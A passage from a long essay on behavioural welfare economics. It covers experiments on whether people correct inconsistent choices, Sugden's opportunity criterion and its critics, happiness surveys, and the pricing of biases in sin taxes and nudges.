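| Objective theories of welfare | Behavioural context-independence and normative individualism | Depends on what is good for people like Joe |

Bernheim and Rangel can keep part of consumer sovereignty because they infer less from each choice. Misunderstandings aside, they hold only that nothing else on the menu was better than what the person took. Joe's two choices then imply that the cake isn't better than the fruit and the fruit isn't better than the cake. Both can be true in every layout, so the choices no longer contradict each other, but they don't settle how the cake and the fruit rank against each other.

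Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that purification needs normative context-independence, and that this axiom is hard to justify for people whose behaviour depends on context. They call their finding an impossibility result but conclude only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences "might be impossible". They are right to be cautious, because although nobody can hold all four axioms about Joe, an economist can still keep the third and look for mistakes case by case.

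### Mistakes that survive the objection

Bernheim proposes looking for mistakes case by case, and Sugden's 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, called even this similar to purification. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers the book's criticisms. He counts only errors of fact or logic as mistakes, not people's judgments about what matters to them, so he sees no inner rational agent in his definition.

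Sugden partly accepts this. Leaving options unranked when choices conflict requires no inner agent, and he admits he was unfair in his book to call this part of the method unhelpful. But removing a mistaken choice depends on reasoning the person didn't carry out. When Norma misremembers which fruit is in the yellow box, Bernheim relies on what she would have chosen if she had remembered correctly. Sugden thinks this may be unobjectionable, because she has a clear aim and is wrong about how to achieve it.

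Sugden objects to the experiment on compound interest, which treated people's valuations of the simply described payments as correct. He sees a final payment and a rate of return as like two languages for describing the same investment, and investment firms use both. Someone with no financial training may never work out a final payment and then discount it, so there may be no belief about the payment for an economist to correct. He calls it elitist to infer from people's ignorance of a formula that they are making mistakes in everyday decisions.

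Bernheim suggests testing whether the descriptions are equivalent for the person choosing by measuring what people would pay to learn one when they already know the other. Someone who knows only the rate might pay to learn the final payment, while someone who knows the final payment might pay nothing to learn the rate. That would show which description people find informative, without assuming that they reason like economists. One reason to expect this result is that people can plan how to spend $20 in 72 days' time, but have to work out what 1 percent a day comes to before they can plan how to spend it. Sugden is still right that a poor score on a test of compound interest doesn't prove that a particular valuation was mistaken.

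The objection defeats the assumption that one complete ranking lies behind everything a person chooses, but not the case for correcting factual errors. If the cafeteria director learns that vegetarians are avoiding the mince pies because they expect meat, she can label the pies and reasonably claim to be helping them get what they want. But she can't assume that Joe has a true preference between cake and fruit for her layout to satisfy. If she puts the fruit at the front, she will need another justification, such as his health.

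## Do people correct their own inconsistencies?

After redrawing Allais's gambles as a lottery, Savage reconsidered his two choices and withdrew one. Because he made the correction himself, nobody had to guess what he would have wanted had he made no error. He granted that preferences are subjective and so in an important sense cannot be wrong, but added that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

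This is good evidence about Savage, who could have dropped the principle that his choices violated. But he had proposed the principle himself, and other people may care less about it. Allais thought that a sensible person could keep both of the conflicting choices. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant the gambles as an argument about how "the rational man" chooses.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried the test on 29 people with no theory to defend. They gave the participants gambles of Allais's kind, showed them written arguments about their choices, and let them choose again. The violations of Savage's axiom persisted. The sample was tiny and the gambles were imaginary, but two larger experiments have since replicated the result, according to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026).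 The result is still hard to interpret, because someone who reads an argument and doesn't change their choice may have rejected the argument or may not have understood it.

### Accepting a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, call a violation of a rule a mistake if the person would not have broken the rule knowingly. To find such mistakes, they asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, about six rules before showing them any gambles. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it to determine their choices or would rather choose for themselves. For example, someone who accepted transitivity might later choose A over B and B over C, and the experimenters would then pay out A rather than C without asking them to choose between the two.

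Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the reverse of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", to check whether participants would accept any rule an experimenter offered. About 85 percent accepted the standard rules and about 10 percent accepted the reversed ones.

Participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations. Accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and their revised answers could determine what they earned.

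| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you didn't pick changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency: choose the same way next time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence: swapping a part that both gambles share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
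| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chances at every level of prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| **All six** | **468** | **47%** | **13%** | **37%** |
| **All six reversed** | **124** | **20%** | **35%** | **33%** |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

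When people resolved a conflict between a standard rule and their choices, they sided with the rule almost four times as often as with their choices. With the reversed rules, they more often dropped the rule. Infante and colleagues pointed out that the theory doesn't say which of two conflicting choices in Allais's gambles to change. The design avoids this problem by letting participants decide.

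People left more than a third of the conflicts alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect fatigue. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, the share left alone rose from 33 percent at the first chance to revise to 65 percent at the last. But fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people that covered only independence and made participants say whether they wanted to keep their choices. Participants still left 40 percent of the conflicts alone.

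The online results cast some doubt on the claim that violations of independence are mistakes. People changed their gambles to fit independence in 31 percent of violations, but those who had accepted the reversed rule changed their gambles to fit that rule just as often. Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, were about twice as likely to change their gambles to fit independence as to drop it (36 percent against 17). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27 percent against 30). If people revised because they recognised an error, we would expect the more reflective participants to favour independence at least as strongly as the less reflective ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat this evidence as only suggestive.

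One participant said the inconsistent choices were the ones "that troubled me most to choose", and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. This person may have had no settled preference between those gambles and used the rule to decide. If so, the revision created a preference, and an economist would be wrong to read it as the person's earlier "true" preference.

### Which rules do people correct themselves by?

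Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall figure of 47 percent combines rules that people treated very differently. Bayle and colleagues re-analysed the data one rule at a time, counting each person once per rule so that people with many violations didn't dominate the result. They found that people corrected violations of a standard rule significantly more often than violations of its reverse in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The original data contain just seven violations of the reversed consistency rule, so there was little to compare in that case.

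They then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives alone. On average, participants brought 21 percent of their violations into line with the standard rule and 7 percent into line with the reversed one. The effect is real but far smaller than in the Ohio laboratory, where the same calculation gives 71 and 17 percent. Many online participants probably hadn't understood what they were agreeing to, which may explain the smaller effect. In the new sample, 51 percent accepted the reversed rule, under which someone who picks A from a menu of A, B and C gets B when only A and B remain, and hardly anyone could want that.

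For independence, Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations. People may reject the rule, in which case economists have no grounds for using it to correct their choices. Or they may accept the rule but fail to see that they have broken it, because rules about mixtures of gambles are hard to apply. Their mistakes are then real even though nobody fixes them. An experiment that only counts revisions can't distinguish between these explanations.

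### Showing people the same choice twice

People may find it easier to judge two concrete choices than an abstract rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investments in several ways. One version might describe two successive 50 percent chances, and another the equivalent single 25 percent chance. Students who chose differently in the two versions then saw both choices on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. Of the 275 students invited back a few weeks later, 237 returned and repeated the procedure.

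Among these 237, inconsistencies between versions fell from 22.4 percent of the possible cases to 8.4 percent by the end of the second session. Circular choices fell from 38.1 percent to 5.3 percent.

Some of these revisions could be attempts to please the experimenters, since students may take a screen that points out a conflict as a sign that they made a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues accept that every design of this kind creates pressure to please. They also prompted students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent, and students changed only 1.9 percent of these, compared with 46 percent of the inconsistent ones. This shows that students weren't revising at random, but it doesn't rule out a wish to please, because a student eager to please would also leave consistent answers alone.

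A better reason to think the students meant their revisions is that they wouldn't adopt one rule. Under that rule, roughly, your choice should not depend on what you would have had in circumstances that never arose. Violations of it didn't decline at all over the two sessions. Students who were only trying to please would presumably have adopted it too.

Using a standard model of risk aversion, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the revisions reduced the random variation in students' choices by 70 percent. Average risk aversion showed no systematic change, though the estimates of that average are noisy. If this pattern holds more widely, correcting such mistakes would matter more for advice to one saver than for a pension default that has to suit a large group.

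Other experimenters avoid hinting at any rule. In *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, Breig and Feldman (2024) had participants divide a budget between risky prospects and later let them change their decisions. In *Fast then slow*, Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) gave people time to revise choices subject to the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when an inferior version of it is added. The effect declined as people revised, which fits the finding that people correct their choices to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Reconsidering also tends to bring choices closer to expected utility theory.

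Leaving out the rule reduces the pressure to comply, but as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, it also makes it less clear that the later choice is better informed. People may just settle into a habit. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) found that repetition made people's choices more stable without bringing them closer to the gamble with the higher average payoff. A cautious person has good reason to turn that gamble down, so this isn't evidence of error, but it does show that choices can become more consistent without moving towards the standard an economist has in mind.

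### When people can see a reason to break the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the Ohio experiment had made the rules look too good. Participants saw them alongside reversed and meaningless ones, and nothing on the screen suggested why anyone might want to break them. At the University of Bonn, Herweg and colleagues offered 237 people four rules, with no absurd ones for comparison, and called them "choice assistants". They then presented gambles in a way that let people anticipate regret. For example:

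| Chance | Option A pays | Option B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Options A and B both pay €30 with a probability of 20 percent, but A pays €9 with a probability of 42 percent and B with only 38 percent. A is better by the dominance rule. Yet someone who takes A has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and learning that B would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might choose B and stand by that choice.

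Everyone reviewed all their choices about a rule together, including people who had declined the rule or never broken it. Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Only about a quarter of the 948 combinations of a person and a rule were clear violations, and 70 percent of those were intentional. Fifty-five people broke rules only intentionally, 26 broke them only by mistake, and 26 never broke one. The other 130 people fit none of these groups.

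"Intentional" is too strong a word for some of these cases. A person can decline a choice assistant because they like to make their own decisions, and then leave their gambles unchanged because they are tired. Only 29 percent of the cases classed as intentional involved a person who first accepted the rule and later dropped it. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had accepted a rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. For dominance, it fell from 45 percent to 13 percent.

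The appropriate count depends on what an economist wants to do with it. Knowing that a person accepted a rule helps to justify using it to correct that person's choices, but an economist who wants to justify applying the rule to everybody, as a planner would, can't ignore the people who declined it.

The two laboratories' results differ most on the principle that Savage chose to keep. Allais's two situations differ only in the outcome of an 89 percent chance that both gambles share, so his gambles test what Nielsen and Rehbeck call branch independence. In Ohio, 82 percent of participants accepted that rule, and those who broke it corrected their choices in 12 of 22 cases. In Bonn, 40 percent accepted it, and 91 percent of the clear violations were intentional. There were few violations in Ohio, and the two laboratories presented the rule very differently, so neither result settles whether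 most people would side with Savage or with Allais.

The way gambles are presented also affects whether people violate dominance in the first place. In Bonn, 52 percent of participants did so at least once, but none of another 112 people did when Herweg and colleagues showed them the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and chances.

All these experiments used gambles for modest or hypothetical sums, and the laboratory participants were mostly students. The experimenters often picked questions because they produced violations. Nobody asked a mug owner to reconcile a selling price with a buying price, or an office worker to reconcile choosing an apple one Tuesday with choosing chocolate the next. People who accept that a shared 25 percent chance shouldn't matter may still see nothing wrong with wanting different snacks at different times.

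### Tastes for risk, or trouble with sums?

Economists can also look for mistakes without asking people to revise their choices. In an example from the blog Data Colada, people typically pay more than $1 for a 1 percent chance of $100. They may like long shots, or they may be bad at working out what a long shot is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. Participants valued gambles, such as a 10 percent chance of $25, and "mirrors" of those gambles, such as 10 percent of $25 for certain. That mirror is $2.50, described to resemble the gamble.

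The usual anomalies appeared in both the gambles and the mirrors, often equally strongly. People valued the mirrors as if they were overweighting small probabilities and were averse to losses, although there were no probabilities and nobody could lose. People who did this with the mirrors also tended to do it with the gambles. A taste for risk can't explain why someone would misvalue a guaranteed $2.50, so Oprea attributes much of the behaviour to the difficulty of valuing anything that comes in several parts.

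Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, argue instead that the experiment confused participants. In their re-analysis, the similarity between gambles and mirrors came from the 75 percent of participants who made errors on comprehension questions. Those participants also chose plainly inferior options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Someone who mistook a mirror for a gamble would value the two alike, which would also explain why one predicted the other.

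Oprea responds that some of these criticisms refute claims the original article never made, and that its evidence still shows that complexity affects how people value gambles. A shorter answer, Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, denies that the article rejects prospect theory. Oprea asks whether the behaviour the theory describes reflects preferences or errors.

The comprehension errors are a serious problem for Oprea's strongest conclusion. People who misread the instructions can't tell us much about why others overpay for long shots. But the critics haven't shown that the anomalies are tastes either. Many people also find insurance policies and pension plans confusing, so some of what looks like an attitude to risk in those markets may be confusion.

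The answer matters for the health economists who lower a patient's 0.90 to 0.65 by removing loss aversion and probability weighting. Removing them is a correction if they are slips that the patient would disown, but it overrules a preference if the patient really does dread losses more than expected utility allows. Even if they are slips, the formula has only limited support, because it assumes distortions of a known and steady size. Confusion presumably varies with the person and the difficulty of the question, and it may also affect the utilities that the formula leaves in place. If so, asking a simpler question would help more than improving the formula.

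## Opportunity, agency and objective well-being as replacements for preference satisfaction

When people are asked about their conflicting choices, they revise some and leave others alone, so asking them often fails to produce one consistent set of preferences to satisfy. Sugden proposes that economists stop looking for one. In his 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, he judges economic arrangements by the options they give people, whatever people then choose. Some of his critics think people also need control over how they come to choose. Other researchers would measure well-being directly, by asking people how they are or by using measures such as their health.

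### The opportunity criterion

The criterion for one person is that menu B serves that person's interests better than menu A if it offers everything on A and something more. Joe, who takes whichever dish is at the front of the cafeteria counter, does better with cake and fruit on offer than with cake alone. Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can know that a bigger pension is better without knowing whether you will spend it on a cruise, care or a home for stray dogs.

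The criterion is harder to state for a whole economy, because what one person can buy depends on what others will sell. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, imagines people who each start with some goods and money, and rules that permit each of them certain trades. A combination of trades is feasible for a group if the members can carry it out among themselves. A trade is dominated for someone if the rules also let that person make the same changes in goods and end up with more money. An arrangement satisfies the Strong Opportunity Criterion if:

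1. The trades that people actually choose fit together, so that people buy exactly as much of each good as others sell.
2. For every group, and every combination of trades that is feasible for it, either the rules permit the combination or it is dominated for at least one member.

The second condition means that every group can make any deal that all its members could conceivably want. Suppose apples sell for €1 each, and consider a deal in which Anna sells Ben three apples for €2. Ben can't get that price in the market, but Anna can sell the same apples for €3, so she has no reason to want the deal. If the government banned the sale of apples, Anna and Ben could no longer exchange three apples for €3. Anna couldn't sell three apples on better terms, nor could Ben buy them on better terms, so the ban would violate the criterion.

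Competitive markets always pass. With a single set of prices, everyone may make any trades whose total value, counting money, comes to zero. Take any deal among k people, and let vᵢ be the market value of what person i would gain from it minus the value of what they would give up. Whatever one member gains, another gives up, so

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ = 0.

If every vᵢ is zero, the market permits the deal. Otherwise at least one vᵢ is negative, and that person could make the same changes in goods at market prices and have more money left, so the deal is dominated for them. Sugden also proves a converse, that as an economy grows by adding copies of the same people, the set of arrangements that satisfy the criterion shrinks towards those with a single set of market-clearing prices.

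This argument does not depend on what Anna and Ben prefer, or on whether they would choose the same way tomorrow. It requires only that total demand is predictable enough for someone to set market-clearing prices, and that everybody likes having more money. This is a real achievement, because economists usually derive the efficiency of markets from consistent preferences. But the criterion does not cover distribution, so a market can satisfy it perfectly even if someone with nothing to sell has hardly any options.

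### Advice to citizens

Sugden addresses his recommendations to citizens who might agree on rules for their mutual benefit, not to a planner who acts on their behalf. Collins (2018), in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, quotes his answer to people who ask what he would do about the morbidly obese: "I am not a benevolent autocrat, nor the adviser to one." He also wouldn't comment on a fellow diner's enormous breakfast. His approach doesn't rule out all compulsion. He thinks citizens might need some form of mandatory retirement saving, because people who save nothing can later vote for transfers from those still working.

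Citizens may be less willing to accept a change that reduces their own options. When two countries open their borders to trade, people can make new deals, but the price a farmer gets for grain may fall. Sugden accepts that markets always carry this risk. Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden’s normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, suggests approving such a reform only if it also lets people stick to their earlier choices. Suppose the farmer used to sell a baker ten sacks at €5 each, and trade lowers the price to €3. If the government takes €20 from the baker and gives it to the farmer, both can carry on as before, and the baker can now buy an eleventh sack for €3. However, the government could only set such transfers if it knew what everyone used to trade.

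### Confusing prices, temptation and addiction

A shopper who can't work out which of twenty phone contracts is cheapest still has twenty options, so under a literal reading of the criterion for one person, a confusing menu is no worse than a clear one. But Sugden wants rules against such confusion. According to Collins, he would consider requiring firms to state the joint price of a printer and its cartridges, and giving buyers a cooling-off period after an offer designed to rush them. Restaurants might have to list calories, but he wouldn't consider that rule a failure if diners kept ordering the same food.

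These rules are sensible, but they go beyond counting options, because the cheapest contract was always available and somebody has to decide which facts about it shoppers need. Sugden answers this well for insurance. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print, so they could reasonably authorise a regulator to decide which clauses companies must make prominent.

Sugden's opportunity criterion has more trouble accommodating someone who would pay to have an option removed, such as a drinker who wants the local shop to refuse to serve him. His formal analysis gives no value to the chance to restrict one's own later options. It assumes a "responsible agent", who regards all their future choices as their own, whatever they turn out to be, and so has no wish to prevent any of them. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden grants that he may have presented this ideal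 too uncritically. He also points out that markets can't be relied on to supply self-restraint. If one firm sells gamblers a way to lock themselves out, another will sell them a way back in. The lock may then work only if the government prohibits some voluntary deals, which the criterion treats as a loss.

Sugden accepts that some people would choose outside constraints to protect themselves from passing urges for addictive products, and that a theory addressed to citizens must take this into account. He regards such cases as exceptions, but in 2021 he described his book's scepticism about how often people admit to self-control problems as "perhaps too casual".

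The economist Christian Schubert would instead ask whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden replies that most people doing their weekly shopping would rather have a well-stocked supermarket than a shop full of things they have never tried. He adds that people who want to escape nicotine are probably thinking of lung disease rather than the tastes they might otherwise acquire. He is right on both counts, but a smoker who fears lung disease still needs something that having more options doesn't provide.

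### Bernheim's criticisms

In his 2021 response to the book, Bernheim objected that the criterion is binary, since an economy either satisfies it or doesn't. Sugden agrees that this is a limitation and sketches an extension in which, roughly, opportunity increases when groups gain possible deals without losing any. This lets him say that opening the borders increases opportunity, even if the farmer's options shrink.

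Bernheim also suspected that the criterion would often fail to give useful guidance, as P* does when many choices conflict. Sugden answers that his criterion doesn't depend on what people choose. He is right, but the extension can compare two arrangements only if one offers everything the other does. A city that replaces a car park with a playground adds some options and removes others, so the extension can't rank the two. In the cafeteria, both layouts offer Joe the same dishes, so the director can't use the criterion to choose between them.

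The criterion is more useful to the university that can supply mugs at $5 each. It can offer them at that price and let each student decide whether to buy one, without settling what a mug is worth. It can't do the same with clean air, which it would have to provide to everyone at once. For such goods, Sugden follows the economist James Buchanan, who thought the people who benefit should get as much as they are jointly willing to pay for. An official then has to find out what people are willing to pay, and their answers may depend on the frame.

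Bernheim lastly suggested that economists could restate much of behavioural welfare economics as advice to citizens. Sugden agrees up to a point, but says that citizens must first accept that they make the error. Unless car buyers believe that they give too little attention to fuel costs, an economist can't justify fuel-economy rules to them as a correction of their own mistakes, though the economist may try to persuade them first. Sugden's condition protects people from planners who are too quick to see errors, but it also leaves real errors uncorrected when people refuse to acknowledge them.

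### Control over how one chooses

Dold and Lewis (2023), in *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics*, share many of Sugden's doubts about preference satisfaction but think people want more than options. They take from Amartya Sen a distinction between opportunity freedom (the options a person can actually achieve) and process freedom (control over how the choice comes about). Someone may want to speak for herself at a meeting even if a colleague would put her case better. On their account, process freedom also requires the ability to reflect on one's changing preferences, to imagine what one could do with an opportunity, and to judge whether it fits one's wider aims.

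This explains what is wrong with the twenty confusing phone contracts, since a shopper can have every option and still feel unable to choose well. Longer menus may also make people rely more on cues such as an option's position. Researchers disagree about how common such problems are. In a well-known experiment, shoppers were less likely to buy jam after seeing a display of 24 flavours than after seeing one of six, but Sugden notes that later research has not replicated the result and that Amazon and Wal-Mart thrive by offering enormous ranges. He takes the problem more seriously for pensions and insurance, where people often have no settled preferences to guide them.

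Dold and Lewis want governments to cut needless paperwork and teach people to make decisions, without prejudging what they should want. This is more compatible with respecting people's judgment than a default that works through inertia. But teaching doesn't always help, as with the video about compound interest. A government that wants to improve people's abilities also still needs some way to tell a better decision from a worse one.

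It is also unclear how much reflection process freedom requires. Sen values the freedom to examine one's preferences whether or not one uses it. Dold and Lewis are stricter. They say that someone whom a framing effect leads to an option she is happy with has hardly enjoyed process freedom unless she gave the matter at least minimal thought. Many routine choices, such as what to eat for lunch, would probably not meet that standard.

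In response to a similar argument by Dold and Mario Rizzo, Sugden asks what could govern his choices if not ordinary human psychology. He treats a sense of control much like health, as something a person can weigh when choosing between, say, a well-paid job and a more interesting one. This works when the person can choose how much control to have, but it doesn't help a shopper whose phone company has deliberately made its prices confusing.

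### Asking people how they are

Bernheim has objections to surveys of happiness and life satisfaction, even though they seem to avoid these problems by asking people directly whether their lives are going better. He worries about how people understand the words, and he also objects that the numbers have no units. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone may use 4 to mean "typical for me" and keep using it after their circumstances change.

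He gives the example of people with a colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. They report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to have it reversed. Bernheim thinks they probably now rate their happiness against a new normal. But the amounts they would pay could be misleading too. Sugden quotes Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing matters as much as it seems to while one is thinking about it, and deciding how much to pay for a reversal makes patients think about the colostomy.

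People may also be reluctant to admit that they are unhappy. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 out of 7, though such ratings were common when people described the past. People who predicted how happy they would say they were after some misfortune also gave higher numbers than a separate group who predicted how happy they would feel.

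Even perfectly honest reports wouldn't show how to weigh one time against another. An app that recorded the consultant's happiness every hour could show how much she enjoyed Saturday with her family and how much she later enjoyed the reward for working, but not how much the later enjoyment should count when she decides.

Bernheim prefers to use survey answers only to predict choices. A practical advantage is that when "happiness" favours one policy and "life satisfaction" another, a researcher needn't decide which is the true measure of welfare. The researcher can use both, along with other evidence, according to how well they predict choices. Bernheim reports experimental evidence that this approach greatly reduces error and bias compared with taking the answers at face value.

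This is persuasive when the researcher has sound choices to check the predictions against. It is less persuasive for commuting, another of his examples. If people misjudge how a long commute will feel, he would use commuters' reported well-being to infer where they would have chosen to live had they known. People's actual choices are in doubt here, so he would be using the survey for more than predicting choices. This comes close to using reported well-being as the measure of welfare, unless the researcher can also observe people who have tried both long and short commutes and then moved.

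Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) combine choices and survey answers to measure welfare when the act of choosing causes guilt, pride or anxiety, as when someone splits money to avoid feeling guilty. They describe each outcome by the sensations it produces and use both kinds of evidence to value it. They find that standard choice-based methods mismeasure welfare in such cases, but that reported happiness and satisfaction are not enough by themselves either.

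### Do preference-based measures already contain objective judgments?

An official could also ignore both choices and feelings and measure things that are good for almost anyone, such as health. An official who measures several such goods also has to decide how much each counts. Many economists avoid objective measures because they don't want to decide what is good for other people.

Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that every workable version of the revealed-preference approach already depends on claims about what is good for people regardless of their own attitudes, hidden in its technical assumptions. To infer welfare from behaviour, economists must decide how to divide the world into options, what preferences are about, what rule leads from preferences to choices, what "social technology" applies, and how preferences relate to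 experience. Behaviour does not settle any of these five questions, and people often have no experience of new options to guide them.

The first part of the argument is convincing. Nobody can tell from Erna's choices alone whether taking the last apple is the same option as taking one of two pieces of fruit. Norman, Norma and Felicity agreed about every lunch a customer would choose but disagreed about which was best.

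An assumption that fills such a gap can be a claim about people's attitudes rather than an objective judgment about the good. For example, an economist who assumes that students don't value owning a mug for its own sake can ask them. Bernheim thinks some reliance on such answers is probably unavoidable, and less troublesome than asking people how much they care. If the economist drops the assumption when the students disagree, their attitudes still determine the result. The assumption is an objective judgment if the economist would keep it whatever they said. Setting the consultant's β to 1 is also an objective judgment if nothing she could say about her Saturday would count against it. Kolmar's conclusion fits many attempts to purify preferences, but it is too strong as a claim about all of them. Fumagalli defends informed-preference theories against a related charge, that they rest on dubious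 normative commitments.

Sugden's criterion also depends on assumptions of this kind. It assumes that more money is always better, so it treats a deal as dominated if someone could have the same goods and more money. But a recovering gambler who wants her wages kept out of reach might prefer the deal that leaves her with less money.

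## Corrected preferences in taxes, labels and defaults

An official who wants to tax sugary drinks because people drink more of them than is good for them has to decide how large the mistake is, in cents per ounce. The mistake creates what economists call an internality, a cost that people impose on themselves and do not take into account when they choose. To put a price on it, economists compare choices they suspect are biased with choices they assume are not, then calculate what price change would have produced the same difference in consumption.

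### Putting a price on a mistake

American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. In *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft tested whether shoppers allow for it. For three weeks they added tags to about 750 products in a Californian grocery shop, showing the price with the 7.375 percent tax included. Sales fell by about 7.6 percent compared with products and shops that had no such tags. Ordinary price changes suggested that a 1 percent rise in price cuts sales of these goods by 1.59 percent, so the tags had the same effect as a price rise of

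7.6 / 1.59 = 4.8 percent.

Shoppers who saw only the usual price tags behaved as if they were ignoring about 65 percent of the tax. On a $5 bottle of shampoo, that is about 24 cents of the 37-cent tax.

Those 24 cents measure a mistake only if the new tags corrected one, and Bernheim faults this study for assuming without proof that they did. In the study's survey, most shoppers knew which goods were taxable. They may have forgotten about the tax at the shelf, but the tags may also have put them off by reminding them of a tax they resent. One way to find out would be to ask shoppers, as they reach for the shampoo, what they are about to pay. If they say $5, leaving out the tax, they have misunderstood the price, and only the choices made with the new tags should count. If they say $5.37, including it, there is no sign of a misunderstanding, so both sets of choices count and the bias could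 be anything from nothing to 24 cents.

### From the bias to the tax

Suppose a drink is worth v to a buyer who overestimates its value by b. At a price of p, the buyer takes it when

v + b > p,

but is better off with it only when v > p. A tax of t changes the buyer's rule to v + b > p + t. If t = b, the two errors cancel and the buyer takes the drink exactly when it is worth the original price. If each drink also costs other people e, the right tax is b + e. The tax payment itself is not a loss to society, since the government can hand the money back.

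Biases differ from person to person, so the best single tax matches the average bias, with more weight on people whose purchases respond more to price.

Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky applied this reasoning to soda in *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019). They tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked how far they agreed that they drink sugary drinks "more often than I should". Their standard of an unbiased consumer was someone who knows as much as a dietitian (a score of 0.92 out of 1) and who doesn't agree with that statement at all (a self-control score of 1). They estimated how much more people drink when they fall short of this standard, then used the price of soda and the response of demand to price to convert the excess into money. With their estimates, the bias in cents per ounce is roughly

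2.23 × (0.92 − knowledge) + 2.15 × (1 − self-control).

They concluded that the average household would drink about a third less if it met the standard. They put the health costs that fall on others at 0.85 cents an ounce, and they estimated the optimal national tax at 1 to 2.1 cents an ounce, or 12 to 25 cents on a can. Poorer households drink more soda and so would pay more of the tax, which is a reason to lower it. But they also seem to be more biased, so they would gain more from the correction. For a single city, the best tax could be up to 60 percent lower, because people would shop outside the city.

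The weak point is the step from survey answers to mistakes. People who study nutrition may have had less of a taste for soda to begin with, and the estimates are right only if the statistical controls deal with this. The self-control question also matters a great deal. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, reuse the formula for a group of soda drinkers who scored 0.70 for knowledge and 0.41 for self-control on average. That gives

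0.49 + 1.27 = 1.76 cents an ounce,

and nearly three quarters of it comes from the answer about drinking too much. Someone who doesn't know how much sugar is in lemonade has misunderstood what they are buying, which meets the first condition of Bernheim's test for a mistake. Someone who knows and still says they drink too much may want help, like Harsanyi's smoker Jack, or may be repeating what a doctor told them. If only the gap in knowledge counted, a tax designed for this group would be 1.34 cents an ounce, including the cost to others, instead of 2.61.

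### Why the average effect of a nudge misleads

Researchers usually call a label a success if people on average buy less of the harmful product. Consider two buyers, one who overvalues a drink by $1 and one who makes no mistake. Suppose each extra drink is worth $1 less to a buyer than the one before. A buyer who overvalues drinks by x dollars then buys x too many. On average, these extra drinks are worth x/2 dollars less than they cost, so the buyer loses x²/2 dollars. The first buyer therefore loses $0.50 and the second loses nothing. The same formula applies to someone who undervalues drinks and buys too few.

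Each of the nudges below lowers the buyers' valuations by $0.50 on average.

| Nudge | Error left, biased buyer | Error left, unbiased buyer | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Moves only the biased buyer, by $1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Moves both buyers by $0.50 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.25 |
| Moves only the unbiased buyer, by $1 | $1.00 | −$1.00 | $1.00 |

A study that measured only the average would show the same effect for all three nudges, although one removes the whole loss and another doubles it. The last case is quite plausible for a health warning. People who never think about their health may ignore it, while people who already worry about sugar may give up a drink they would have been right to enjoy.

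A tax of $0.50 has the same effect as the nudge that moves both buyers equally. Once the government has set the best tax, the average error is zero, so a nudge can help only by making people's errors more alike.

### Fuel economy and sugary drink labels

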